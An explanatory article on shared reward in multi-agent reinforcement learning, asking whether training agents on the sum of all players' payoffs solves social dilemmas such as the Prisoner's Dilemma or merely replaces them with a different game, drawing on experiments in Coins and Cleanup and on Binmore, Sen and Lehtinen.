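# Shared reward and social dilemmas: whether it solves them or removes them

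## What is a social dilemma, and what is a shared reward?

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all of them do worse when everyone acts selfishly than when everyone cooperates. In game theory, a game is any situation in which the results of each player's choices depend on what others choose, such as fishing crews drawing on one stock of fish. Computer scientists encounter social dilemmas when they train several learning programs, called agents, in the same environment. Agents that each pursue their own score tend to reach the outcome that is bad for everyone. A common remedy is to train every agent on the sum of all the agents' scores, called a shared reward. Researchers disagree about whether this solves the dilemma or only removes it.

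### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), its discovery usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. A prosecutor separates two prisoners and offers each the same bargain. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole; if both stay silent, both face only a minor firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the other prisoner) and confessing as defecting. In points, where more is better, the game can look like this, with Row's payoff first in each cell and Column's second:

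| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets more by defecting in either case, so defection *dominates* cooperation. A *best response* is the choice that gets a player the most, given what the others do. Here, defection is the best response to either choice. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each, but either could then get 3 by defecting.

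The same numbers also describe an exchange. Whatever the partner does, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and hands the partner 2.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, separate two motives for defecting. Greed is the temptation to exploit a cooperator (for 3 instead of 2), and fear is the wish to avoid being exploited (and get 1 instead of 0). The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both. They also count some milder games as social dilemmas, such as Chicken, which involves only greed, and Stag Hunt, which involves only fear. In Stag Hunt, a player sure of its partner's cooperation therefore has no reason to defect. They also require that mutual cooperation beat taking turns at exploiting each other. It does here, since mutual cooperation gives each player 2, while alternating between 3 and 0 averages 1.5.

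When the game is repeated, defecting in every round is still an equilibrium, but cooperation can be one too if the players don't know which round will be the last. For example, a player using the Grim strategy cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects forever. Nash described this strategy in his comments on Flood and Dresher's draft. Against Grim, steady cooperation earns 2 per round, while defecting earns 3 once and at most 1 per round after that. If a player values each round at a fraction γ of the round before, cooperating is worth 2/(1 − γ) and defecting is worth at most 3 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperating is at least as good whenever γ is ½ or more. For patient players, both cooperation and constant defection are therefore equilibria, and the theory doesn't determine which one learning agents will reach.

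### Markov games and Coins

In the matrix, cooperating is a single move. Leibo and colleagues object that real dilemmas play out over time, that players can be more or less cooperative, and that "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole patterns of behavior. Overfishing, for example, happens over many catches.

Researchers therefore use Markov games. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give the standard definition. There is a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions for each player. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and each player *i* has its own reward function *r*ᵢ. A player's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually at random with probabilities that depend on what it observes. Its aim is to maximise its expected total reward, with later steps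 discounted by γ:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step *t* and $a_t$ the joint action of all players. The matrix above is the special case with one state.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, define when such a game is a dilemma by sorting policies into cooperative and defecting ones and setting three conditions: a player's switch from defecting to cooperating always raises the total of everyone's rewards; each player gets more reward by defecting against at least some behaviour by the others; and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. The first condition makes raising the total reward part of the definition of cooperation. This is natural when the players are in symmetrical positions, but less so when one of them would make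 most of the sacrifice.

Many of the experiments use a small Markov game called Coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, put two players on a five-by-five board where coins of two colours appear. Each player owns a colour. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. A player who leaves a partner's coin alone therefore gives up 1 point and spares the partner a loss of 2. This is the same trade-off as in the matrix, but the players now have to move across a board to act on it. Suppose 100 coins appear, half of each colour. If each player collects only its own, both finish with 50 points. If both take whatever is nearest and split the coins of each colour evenly, each gains 50 points from its own coins and loses 50 because of the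 other's, for a total of zero.

### What agents learn from their own payoffs

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. An agent starts with a roughly random policy and plays, then an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high reward more likely. With several agents, the usual procedure is *self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies of itself or against others that are learning alongside it. Each learner typically treats its partners as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this is correct when the partners' policies stay fixed but incorrect when the partners are also learning, as in self-play.

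A model in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) shows why such learners drift toward defection. In the model, players react only to the partner's last move. Let *c* be what a player loses by cooperating, *b* what the partner gains, and *r* how much likelier the partner is to cooperate after a cooperation than after a defection. Each extra unit of cooperation loses the player *c* and brings back *br*, so a learner that adjusts its policy step by step to raise its own payoff moves toward cooperation only when *r* exceeds *c/b*. In the matrix above, *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, so *r* must exceed 50 percentage points. For a partner with a fresh random policy, *r* is zero on average. Early learning therefore tends to move toward defection, and once both players defect habitually, neither gains by cooperating alone.

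Experiments mostly confirm this. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that independent learners starting from random policies in the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learn to defect with high probability. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of agents on Coins, rewarding each agent only for its own points, and the agents learned to pick up coins of every colour. Agents also learned to defect in 18 runs of a modified Pong, where scoring earns a player 1 point and takes 2 from the opponent, so the players do best together if neither scores. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Lerer and Peysakhovich gave the learners a memory of the previous round and started every game as if both had just cooperated. Even then, cooperation emerged reliably only after they had changed the payoffs so much that cooperating was the dominant choice and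 the game was no longer a dilemma.

Language models also learn to defect in social dilemmas, although they start with human habits of cooperation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player dilemmas. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves relabelled A and B, every model at first earned better payoffs than greedy play would, but moved toward defection as training went on. In another game, the players exchange messages about how much each values a pile of coins before they propose a split. The trained agents told the truth about their private information and then claimed all the coins.

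The simplest form of self-play tends to produce defection, but self-interested learners sometimes cooperate when something other than the payoffs is changed. One such change is group size. In a game where players harvest apples that regrow more slowly as the stock falls, Willis and colleagues found that groups of two to four self-interested learners sustained the orchard in all five runs, while groups of five to seven depleted it. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) includes a map of the Prisoner's Dilemma with regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection, depending on how fast the two players learn and how much they value the future. Wolfe and Plotkin's simulated population of 2,500 fell into permanent defection when everyone learned at the same rate, but settled on a forgiving kind of reciprocity when the rates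 varied. Training partners also matter. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that self-interested agents cooperated if they played half their training games against randomly drawn fixed strategies, but defected if they trained only against another learner.

### Shared reward

Shared reward alters the payoffs, or at least the numbers the agents train on. In a game with *n* players, every agent *i* trains on

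$$r_i^{\text{shared}}(s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j(s,a)$$

in place of its own $r_i(s,a)$. Some researchers divide the sum by *n* and use the average. This changes the scale and leaves the ranking of policies as it was, so for the present question the two are the same thing. "Team reward" and "collective reward" are other names for it.

Du and colleagues distinguish between games in which the players have one common reward from the start and *mixed-motive* games, in which each player has its own reward and these rewards partly conflict. Robots carrying a table for a single employer are an example of the first kind, since they have no separate rewards to add up. The dispute concerns mixed-motive games in which the designer trains each player on everyone's total payoff instead of its own.

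Shared reward is attractive because it removes the temptation to defect. Cooperating in the matrix lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so an agent maximising the sum always does better by cooperating. Training also becomes simpler in theory. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that it is equivalent to training a single super-agent that controls both players and pursues one score, so the usual convergence guarantees for a lone learner apply. Their agents trained this way on Coins picked up only their own colour and averaged 68 points each when playing one another, while selfishly trained pairs averaged 2. In the message game of Piche and colleagues, the corresponding averages per round were 49.9 and 27.5.

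### Payoffs and rewards, training and deployment

Those scores are in points of the original game. Suppose points are money and each agent acts for an *owner*, the person or organisation whose interests it is supposed to serve. The *original payoffs* are what the owners receive. The *training reward* is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a policy, and the designer can set it to anything. If Row cooperates while Column defects, Row's training reward under sharing is 3, but Row's owner still gets 0.

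Designers often train agents on a reward that differs from the original payoffs, and advocates of reciprocity do this too. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives some of its agents a bonus for matching how kindly a partner behaves. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) adds a reward term for repaying help and harm. So the objection to shared reward cannot simply be that the designer changed the training reward.

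Training also differs from deployment, when the finished agent is used. During training, the designer may control every player and see every reward. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's setup, the agent can practise the game as much as its designer likes, but then it plays once with an unknown partner. In the basic case, its policy is fixed by then, and the training reward no longer has any effect. The partner may behave quite differently from the agent, and both receive the original payoffs. The 68 points in Coins came from pairs in which both agents had trained on the sum of their rewards.

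Eccles and colleagues make three complaints about shared reward: an agent that collects reward for its partners' work may learn to be lazy, selfish learners will free-ride on agents trained this way, and in many real situations an agent has no access to anyone else's rewards. Zhou and colleagues add that agents with generous rewards cannot restrain partners who lack them. On this view, the designer has replaced the dilemma with an easier game, and the agents will still face the dilemma when deployed. The defence is that a designer who controls all the agents wants the highest total reward, and shared reward is a direct way to get it. Where the agents have different owners, Willis and colleagues propose that the players contract to exchange portions of their future rewards, so that sharing changes what each player actually receives.

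## What does adding up the rewards do to the incentives?

Adding the two payoffs in each cell of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives one number per cell, and both agents train on it:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4 | 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3 | 2 |

If Column cooperates, Row's training reward is 4 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row's reward is 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Cooperation now dominates defection for Row, and by symmetry for Column, so mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium. A team-trained agent therefore cooperates whatever its partner does, which works well with a teammate but lets an outsider exploit it.

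*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) borrows two terms from social psychology, the "given matrix" set by the rules of the game and the "effective matrix" on which the agents act. Shared reward changes the effective matrix but not the given matrix. In this example the change makes cooperation dominant, but in some Prisoner's Dilemmas it doesn't.

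### When cooperation becomes dominant

Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T (the temptation), and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Each player gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. In the example, T, R, P and S were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

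Under shared reward the totals are 2R if both cooperate, T + S if one does, and 2P if neither does. With a cooperating partner, an agent does better by cooperating if 2R > T + S. With a defecting partner, it does better by cooperating if T + S > 2P. Cooperation therefore dominates only if

$$2R > T + S > 2P$$

The left half, 2R > T + S, means that when a player defects against a cooperator, the cooperator loses more (R − S) than the defector gains (T − R). The right half, T + S > 2P, means that when a player cooperates with a defector, the defector gains more (T − P) than the cooperator loses (P − S). A Prisoner's Dilemma always has 2R > 2P, but T + S can lie above, below or between them. In the example it is halfway between them, at 3, because each cooperator adds 1 to the total.

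For two players, this condition is the same as the first requirement in Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, that a switch to cooperating always raises the total. Under their definition, shared reward makes cooperation dominant in every social dilemma, because games where it would fail don't count as social dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues' definition includes only the left half of the condition, that mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploitation.

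Because 2R is larger than 2P, a game can fail one half of the condition but not both. Changing a single payoff in the example produces each failure:

| T, R, P, S | Total if both cooperate | Total if one cooperates | Total if both defect | Equilibria under shared reward (without randomising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Both cooperate |
| 3, 2, 1, −2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
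| 6, 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 | One cooperates and the other defects |

### When a lone cooperator lowers the total

With S = −2, selfish players still defect, since defecting gives each a higher reward whatever the other does. Under shared reward, cooperating with a cooperator raises the total from 1 to 4, but cooperating with a defector lowers it from 2 to 1. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium. The agents no longer have conflicting interests, since both do better with a total of 4 than with 2, but each should cooperate only if it expects the other to. They still face a coordination problem much like Stag Hunt.

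Whether agents learn to cooperate depends on where learning starts. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns an average training reward of 1 + 3*p* and defecting earns 2 − *p*, so cooperating is better once *p* exceeds ¼. Agents that start with random moves should therefore learn to cooperate, while a pair of habitual defectors could keep defecting.

With more than two actions, even agents that start by choosing at random can settle on a lower payoff than they could get. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents share one payoff and each picks one of three actions. If they match, they score 10 on the first action, 6 on the second and 4 on the third. If one picks the first and the other the second, they lose 20, and any other mismatch scores 0. Against a partner who is still choosing at random, the three actions average −3.3, −4.7 and 1.3. Agents that learn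 separately therefore settle on the third action and score 4, although they would score 10 if both chose the first.

### When a lone defector raises the total

With T = 6 and S = 0, the total reward is 4 if both agents cooperate, 6 if only one does and 2 if neither does. The highest total therefore requires one agent to exploit the other. The defector's owner gets 6 and the cooperator's owner gets 0, but the cooperator's owner would have received 1 if both agents had been selfish.

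The agents also have to settle which of them cooperates. If they are identical and choose independently, they do best when each cooperates two-thirds of the time, for an average total of 4.67. If they play repeatedly and take turns, they get a total of 6 every round. That averages 3 per owner, more than the 2 each gets from mutual cooperation. So the highest total can be good for both owners over many rounds, but in a single game, or with fixed roles, one owner gets less than from mutual cooperation.

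It can be hard to tell from a game's rules whether the condition holds. In Externality Mushrooms, a five-player environment that Willis and colleagues tested, a red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it, a green one gives 2 points split among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 points split among everyone except the eater. The total reward was highest when one of the five players used the more selfish policy, even though the rules look like a standard dilemma between private and public benefit. Moving training towards shared reward lowered the total slightly. The game only partly resembles the T = 6 matrix, because players generally did better for themselves by cooperating.

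### More than two players

In a public goods game, each of four players holds 1 unit and can put any part of it into a common fund. The fund is worth 1.6 times what goes in, and the players split it equally. If player *i* contributes $c_i$, its payoff is

$$1 - c_i + \frac{1.6}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} c_j$$

A player who contributes 1 unit gets 0.4 back, for a net loss of 0.6, and gives each of the other three 0.4. The group gives up 1 and gets 1.6, for a net gain of 0.6. Selfish players contribute nothing and each end with 1. If three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the three get 1.2 each and the free-rider gets 2.2.

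Adding the four payoffs gives $4 + 0.6\sum_j c_j$. Under shared reward, each unit contributed adds 0.6 to every agent's training reward, so full contribution is the dominant strategy and each owner ends with 1.6. With *n* players and a multiplier *k*, contributing a unit changes the contributor's own payoff by *k/n* − 1 and the group's total by *k* − 1, so sharing reverses the incentive whenever *k* is between 1 and *n*. Sharing only part of the reward can be enough. A contribution adds the same amount to the shared reward however many others contribute, so neither of the two failures can occur.

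If a public good needs a minimum number of contributors, agents that share the summed reward can still get stuck at a poor outcome, and the best total can leave some of them with less reward of their own than if nobody had contributed. Both can happen in Escape Room, a game in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026). Five agents each choose to pull a lever, go to a door or stay put. Pulling loses an agent 1 point, and if at least three pull in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door gets 10. The best total is 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door. But if nobody is pulling, one agent that starts to pull lowers the total from 0 to −1, so staying put is an equilibrium even under shared reward. At the best total, the three agents at the lever each have an individual reward of −1, when they would have had 0 if everyone had stayed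 put.

In practice, the coordination problem was easier to solve. Mohamed and colleagues found that agents rewarded for the others' outcomes as well as their own reached 17, while selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. But in every group that learned to open the door, the same agents gave up reward to pull the lever in every episode.

### Why one controller could do the job

Lerer and Peysakhovich noted that shared reward amounts to training a single super-agent. Suppose that one program observes the state of a Markov game and chooses every player's move. Its action at each step is the list of moves $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, and its reward is the sum of the payoffs. This is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, since there are no other players whose choices the program must predict. Separate team-trained agents are trained to maximize the same sum, so any plan that is best for the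 program is also best for each of them, as measured by its training reward.

Policies that achieve the best total are therefore always an equilibrium of the shared-reward game. Garrido-Merchán proves this by contradiction: if one agent could raise its reward by changing only its own policy, the change would raise the total, so the original total would not have been the best. This isn't true of the original Prisoner's Dilemma, where either player can gain by defecting from the outcome with the best total, 4. Even under shared reward, an equilibrium may fall short of the best total, as mutual defection does when S = −2.

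A single controller that solved its learning problem would avoid that equilibrium, because it could change both moves at once, which separate agents can't do. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, a paper on cooperative planning, describes the separate agents' task as choosing individual actions that together make up an optimal joint action. With T = 6, there are two optimal joint actions, and in each, one agent cooperates while the other defects. If each agent plays its part in a different one, they both cooperate, for a total reward of 4, or both defect, for a total of 2.

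Separate agents also can't coordinate their random choices. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (2014) gives the example of a menu where the best policy serves vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal 90% of the time. A single controller can choose the drink and food together, but if two agents choose them independently, each with the right frequencies, they serve a mismatched meal 18% of the time.

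Private information can also make separate agents do worse than a single controller. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a victim is behind one of two doors, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. A controller that sees both signals never has to split the rescuers up and averages 6. If the rescuers lose 2 points for entering different doors, they can average 5.36 by each following their own signal. If they lose 20, they do best to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0. The rescuers have identical interests in both cases, so the loss comes entirely from acting separately.

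The equivalence is therefore exact for planning by a single controller that has all the information and chooses every move. When agents learn or act separately, it guarantees only that they have the same goal. Separate learners may still free-ride on their teammates, the laziness that Eccles and colleagues warned of.

### Which optimum, and who gets the gains

A point adds the same amount to the sum whoever receives it, so dividing a total equally gives the same sum as giving it all to a single owner. Lerer and Peysakhovich set this issue aside for their own method by assuming that all the best policies divide the total in the same way and can be combined freely. They note that where this assumption fails, the players must also settle how to cooperate and how to split the gains.

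Experiments in Cleanup, a common test environment, show what learning agents do when the division of rewards is left open. Agents get 1 point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five on each agent's own reward plus a weighted sum of the others'. The best weight was 0.85, close to an equal sum, and these agents earned higher totals than selfish ones. But in all the training settings they tried, every solution with a total above 20 left at least one agent without a score above zero, and some agents never received any reward.

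More recent experiments found the same division into eaters and cleaners. In the five-player Cleanup experiments of Mohamed and colleagues, the most productive agents trained on their own reward plus a weighted average of the others'. They harvested 1,530 apples per episode, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) trained four agents on the exact average of their rewards. One agent monopolised the apples while another mostly cleaned. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 as one agent takes everything, was 0.558.

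High totals in Cleanup don't require this much inequality. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty for earning more or less than the others. Those agents split both the apples and the cleaning about equally, and their total was only about 12% lower. Kim and Sycara reduced the Gini coefficient to 0.223 at a similar average return. In their method, when the policy changes that would raise an agent's own return and the group average conflict, the agent improves whichever is lower without reducing the other.

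In other games, making the players' rewards equal greatly reduces the total. Kim and Sycara changed Coins so that 15 of every 16 coins belong to the green player. The total is still highest when each player collects only its own colour, so with 160 coins the green player gets 150 points and the red player 10. To even this out, the green player has to leave some of its coins for the red player, and for each one green loses 3 points and red gains 1. After 35 such coins, they have 45 points each, and the total has fallen from 160 to 90. A designer who wants the highest total would reject this trade, but the red player's owner might accept it.

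Caring more about others doesn't make the division of rewards more equal either. McKee and colleagues trained populations of pure altruists, rewarded when the group's points went to others, on an apple-harvesting game in which overharvested patches die. The altruists' total reward per population averaged 1,553, against 588 for selfish populations. But on an equality scale where 1 means equal rewards, the altruists scored 0.29 and the selfish agents 0.90. Most of the altruists held back for the group's sake, while a few specialised in taking the apples.

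Specialisation can be fair if the specialists are compensated. In Cleanup runs by Willis and colleagues, in which agents exchanged part of their rewards, one agent cleaned full-time and harvested no apples. Its owner would receive a share of every apple the others ate if the owners had agreed to the exchange, but would get nothing if the exchange existed only in the training reward.

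## Has a dilemma been solved if its payoffs were replaced?

The objection that shared reward removes a dilemma instead of solving it rests on two premises:

1. The players' payoffs define a social dilemma.
2. Shared reward replaces those payoffs with their sum.

If both are true, agents that cooperate under shared reward are playing a different game, and their cooperation does not solve the original dilemma.

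Standard definitions support the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the Prisoner's Dilemma by the order of its payoffs, and *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* (Hausman, 2015) treats the payoff numbers as each player's ranking of the outcomes. The ranking doesn't have to be selfish. Two charities with different causes could face a Prisoner's Dilemma if each spends heavily to win over the same donors. Caring about others therefore doesn't remove every dilemma. Shared reward goes further and gives all the agents the same goal.

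Lerer and Peysakhovich call policies cooperative if they maximise the sum of both players' payoffs, and they call a game a social dilemma if no cooperative policies form an equilibrium. Under shared reward, cooperative policies always form an equilibrium, so the game that team-trained agents learn is never a social dilemma by this definition.

### The objection in machine learning

In machine learning, critics have mostly objected to the consequences of shared reward. For example, Eccles and colleagues complained in 2019 about laziness, free-riding and access to others' rewards.

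They blame the laziness on "spurious reward", reward that an agent did nothing to earn. In the public goods game described earlier, an agent that contributes nothing still gets 0.6 more training reward whenever a teammate contributes a unit. A learning algorithm can wrongly credit this reward to contributing nothing. The training reward still favors contributing, since the agent would get another 0.6 by contributing a unit of its own, but the algorithm may fail to learn this.

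The complaint that team-trained groups are "exploitable by selfish learning agents" concerns incentives. Better learning wouldn't help, because an agent that has learned to maximise the group's total reward perfectly will still cooperate with a free-rider if that raises the total.

Some alternatives to shared reward also require access to others' rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich's reciprocating agent needs the partner's rewards to learn how to cooperate and to calculate what the partner gains by defecting. Eccles and colleagues' agents don't need the partner's rewards, but they have to observe the partner's situation and actions.

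Zhou and colleagues made a similar but broader complaint in 2024 about any agent whose reward includes the group's results or penalises harm to others. They argue that such agents have "no way of regulating the behavior of other, less magnanimous agents", so these methods are of limited use in social dilemmas without strong guarantees that the other agents are altruistic too.

None of these complaints depends on the original dilemma having disappeared. The complaints about free-riders hold only if it remains, because an agent can be exploited only if there is still something to gain by it. The claim that changing the payoffs changes the game comes from an older argument in economics and philosophy.

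### Binmore and the wrong game

The economist Ken Binmore has argued for decades that people who find reasons to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma are describing a different game. He calls one popular argument for cooperating "a correct analysis of the wrong game". In *Game Theory* (2007), he says the payoff table records what each player would choose if they knew the other's move. A player who wouldn't defect against a known cooperator is therefore not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, regardless of the story used to present the game.

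The same book contains a biological version of shared reward. Two animals contest a resource worth 4 units of reproductive success. If both are passive ("doves"), they split it. If one is aggressive (a "hawk"), it takes everything, and if both are, they fight and end up with 1 each. Between strangers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But a gene can also spread through copies in relatives, so a relative's success counts too, weighted by the chance that the relative carries the same new mutation. The weight is ½ for siblings and 1 for identical twins, which gives these values:

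| | Strangers | Siblings | Identical twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove against a dove | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hawk against a dove | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dove against a hawk | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Hawk against a hawk | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

For twins, the calculation is the same as for shared reward. Being a dove is never worse than being a hawk and is sometimes better, and Binmore calls this game the "Prisoner's Delight". Siblings, who count each other's success at half weight, play Chicken, where it is best to be a hawk against a dove and a dove against a hawk. In this example, caring somewhat about the other player replaces one dilemma with another.

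For Binmore's twins, the summed payoffs are the gene's actual payoffs, because the gene benefits when either twin reproduces. But when two companies train their agents on the sum of both companies' profits, each company still receives only its own. So the companies are still in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though their agents are in something like the Prisoner's Delight.

The second premise is therefore true of the agents' training rewards but false of the owners' original payoffs. If the agents are the players, they never faced a dilemma, so they have not solved one. If the owners are the players, their payoffs are unchanged and the agents are making cooperative moves in the original game, but it remains open whether those moves are good for the owners.

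### Can anyone cooperate in a real Prisoner's Dilemma?

Binmore could reply that cooperative moves show that the owners weren't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This reply depends on revealed preference, the view that payoffs only summarize what players choose. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues that this view can't be right for games, because players never get to choose among all the outcomes.

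Lehtinen uses an example from Daniel Hausman. Darcy can propose to Elizabeth or not, and if he does, she accepts or refuses. Darcy would rather be accepted than refused, but no choice of his could reveal this preference, because Elizabeth decides between those outcomes. His payoffs must therefore represent preferences that he has independently of his choices in the game.

Lehtinen agrees with much of Binmore's conclusion. Analysts should put everything that motivates the players into the payoffs before analysing the game, and not change the payoffs afterwards. If someone cooperates in what was supposed to be a Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff table probably left out something that mattered to them. But a player can still cooperate in a real Prisoner's Dilemma, by choosing an action that is worse by their own preferences.

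Such a choice looks irrational when people make it, and Lehtinen agrees that rational players would defect. A team-trained agent can make it without being irrational, because the agent does what is best by its training reward, though the result may be worse by its owner's preferences. The owner's payoffs can also be measured without watching the agent's choices, for example by counting money.

### Sen and acting on other preferences

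The economist Amartya Sen distinguished the preferences people have from the ones they act on. Peacock's *Conclusion*, a chapter on Sen's critique of self-interest, relates this distinction to acting on an "as-if" ranking. People can follow a moral rule and so behave as if they ranked the outcomes differently. If both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma do this, both do better by their true preferences.

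Shared reward fits this description closely. In the example matrix, each owner actually ranks outcomes by its own payoff, but the agents act on the totals. They therefore cooperate, and each owner gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get with selfish agents, so the substitution makes both better off by their own rankings.

Binmore would count whatever leads people to follow the rule as part of their payoffs, which leaves a single ranking and no dilemma. Whether a person has one ranking or two is hard to settle, because both would have to be inferred from the same behaviour. The two are easy to tell apart for a trained agent, since one is in the owner's accounts and the other is in the training code.

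Sen's argument applies when both players act on the substitute ranking. If only one does, that player gets 0, which is worse by its true preferences than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The argument shows why two owners might want a joint arrangement, but not why either should go first.

### Changing the payoffs as people do

Social psychologists have a more favourable view of changed payoffs. The terms "given matrix" and "effective matrix" come from Harold Kelley and John Thibaut's interdependence theory, in which people turn the first into the second by an "outcome transformation" that reflects how they feel about different divisions of the payoffs. McKee and colleagues build their agents on this theory, which offers an explanation of why people in economic experiments often depart from game theory's predictions.

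Shared reward is one transformation among many. The table shows what Row's choices are worth in the example matrix under four of them:

| Row's move, Column's move | Own payoff | Partner's payoff | Own minus partner's | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

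A player who cares only about the partner's payoff, or about the sum of both payoffs, always does better by cooperating, while a player who is selfish or wants to be ahead always does better by defecting. If people cooperate because they value their partners' payoffs, it would be odd to say that they have never solved a social dilemma, and equally odd to say it of agents built on the same principle.

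In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, but argues that experiments overstate how much people care about them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play, but most of them stop with practice. In public goods experiments, about 90% of people eventually contribute nothing.

On this account, beginners cooperate out of habits they learned in repeated dealings, where others punish cheats. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger found a case that fits when she described a public goods game to research assistants among the Orma, a people in East Africa. They at once called it the "harambee game", after the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. Villages enforce contributions to the real collections, and the Orma gave generously in the experiment even though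 it had no punishment for free-riders.

If Binmore is right, human cooperation is closer to reciprocity than to shared reward. Even if the psychologists are right, a person can stop being generous after a few bad experiences. An agent with a fixed policy and a summed training reward generally can't, so it is a more dependable teammate but also easier to exploit.

The psychological theory also retains the given matrix, so researchers can check whether the transformation helped. McKee and colleagues did this in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. They trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time, and counted the points that the game itself awarded. Selfish populations averaged a total of −9.9. Altruistic populations, which McKee and colleagues compare to earlier work with strong reward sharing, averaged 563.8.

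The altruistic populations did far better when measured by the original payoffs, but not every kind of concern for others helped. Agents trained to prefer an even balance between their own rewards and the others' averaged only 1.1. The best result, 1,938.5, came from mixed populations in which most agents were strongly altruistic, but to different degrees.

### Contracts change the game too

If changing the game were a fault in itself, most known remedies for social dilemmas would not count as solutions. Binmore's *Game Theory* consistently treats such remedies as changes to the game. Suppose two players can each make a visible, binding commitment either to defect or to cooperate only with someone who has made the same conditional commitment. In the book's example, each player gets 2 if both choose the conditional commitment and 1 otherwise. Choosing it is rational, but Binmore says the players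 are now in a different game, called the Film Star Game. An indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is also a different game from a single round.

By this standard, nothing could solve a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and Binmore accepts that. The game lacks the conditions for rational cooperation, so the only way to get rational cooperation is to change the game to supply them. The important question is then which changes are acceptable.

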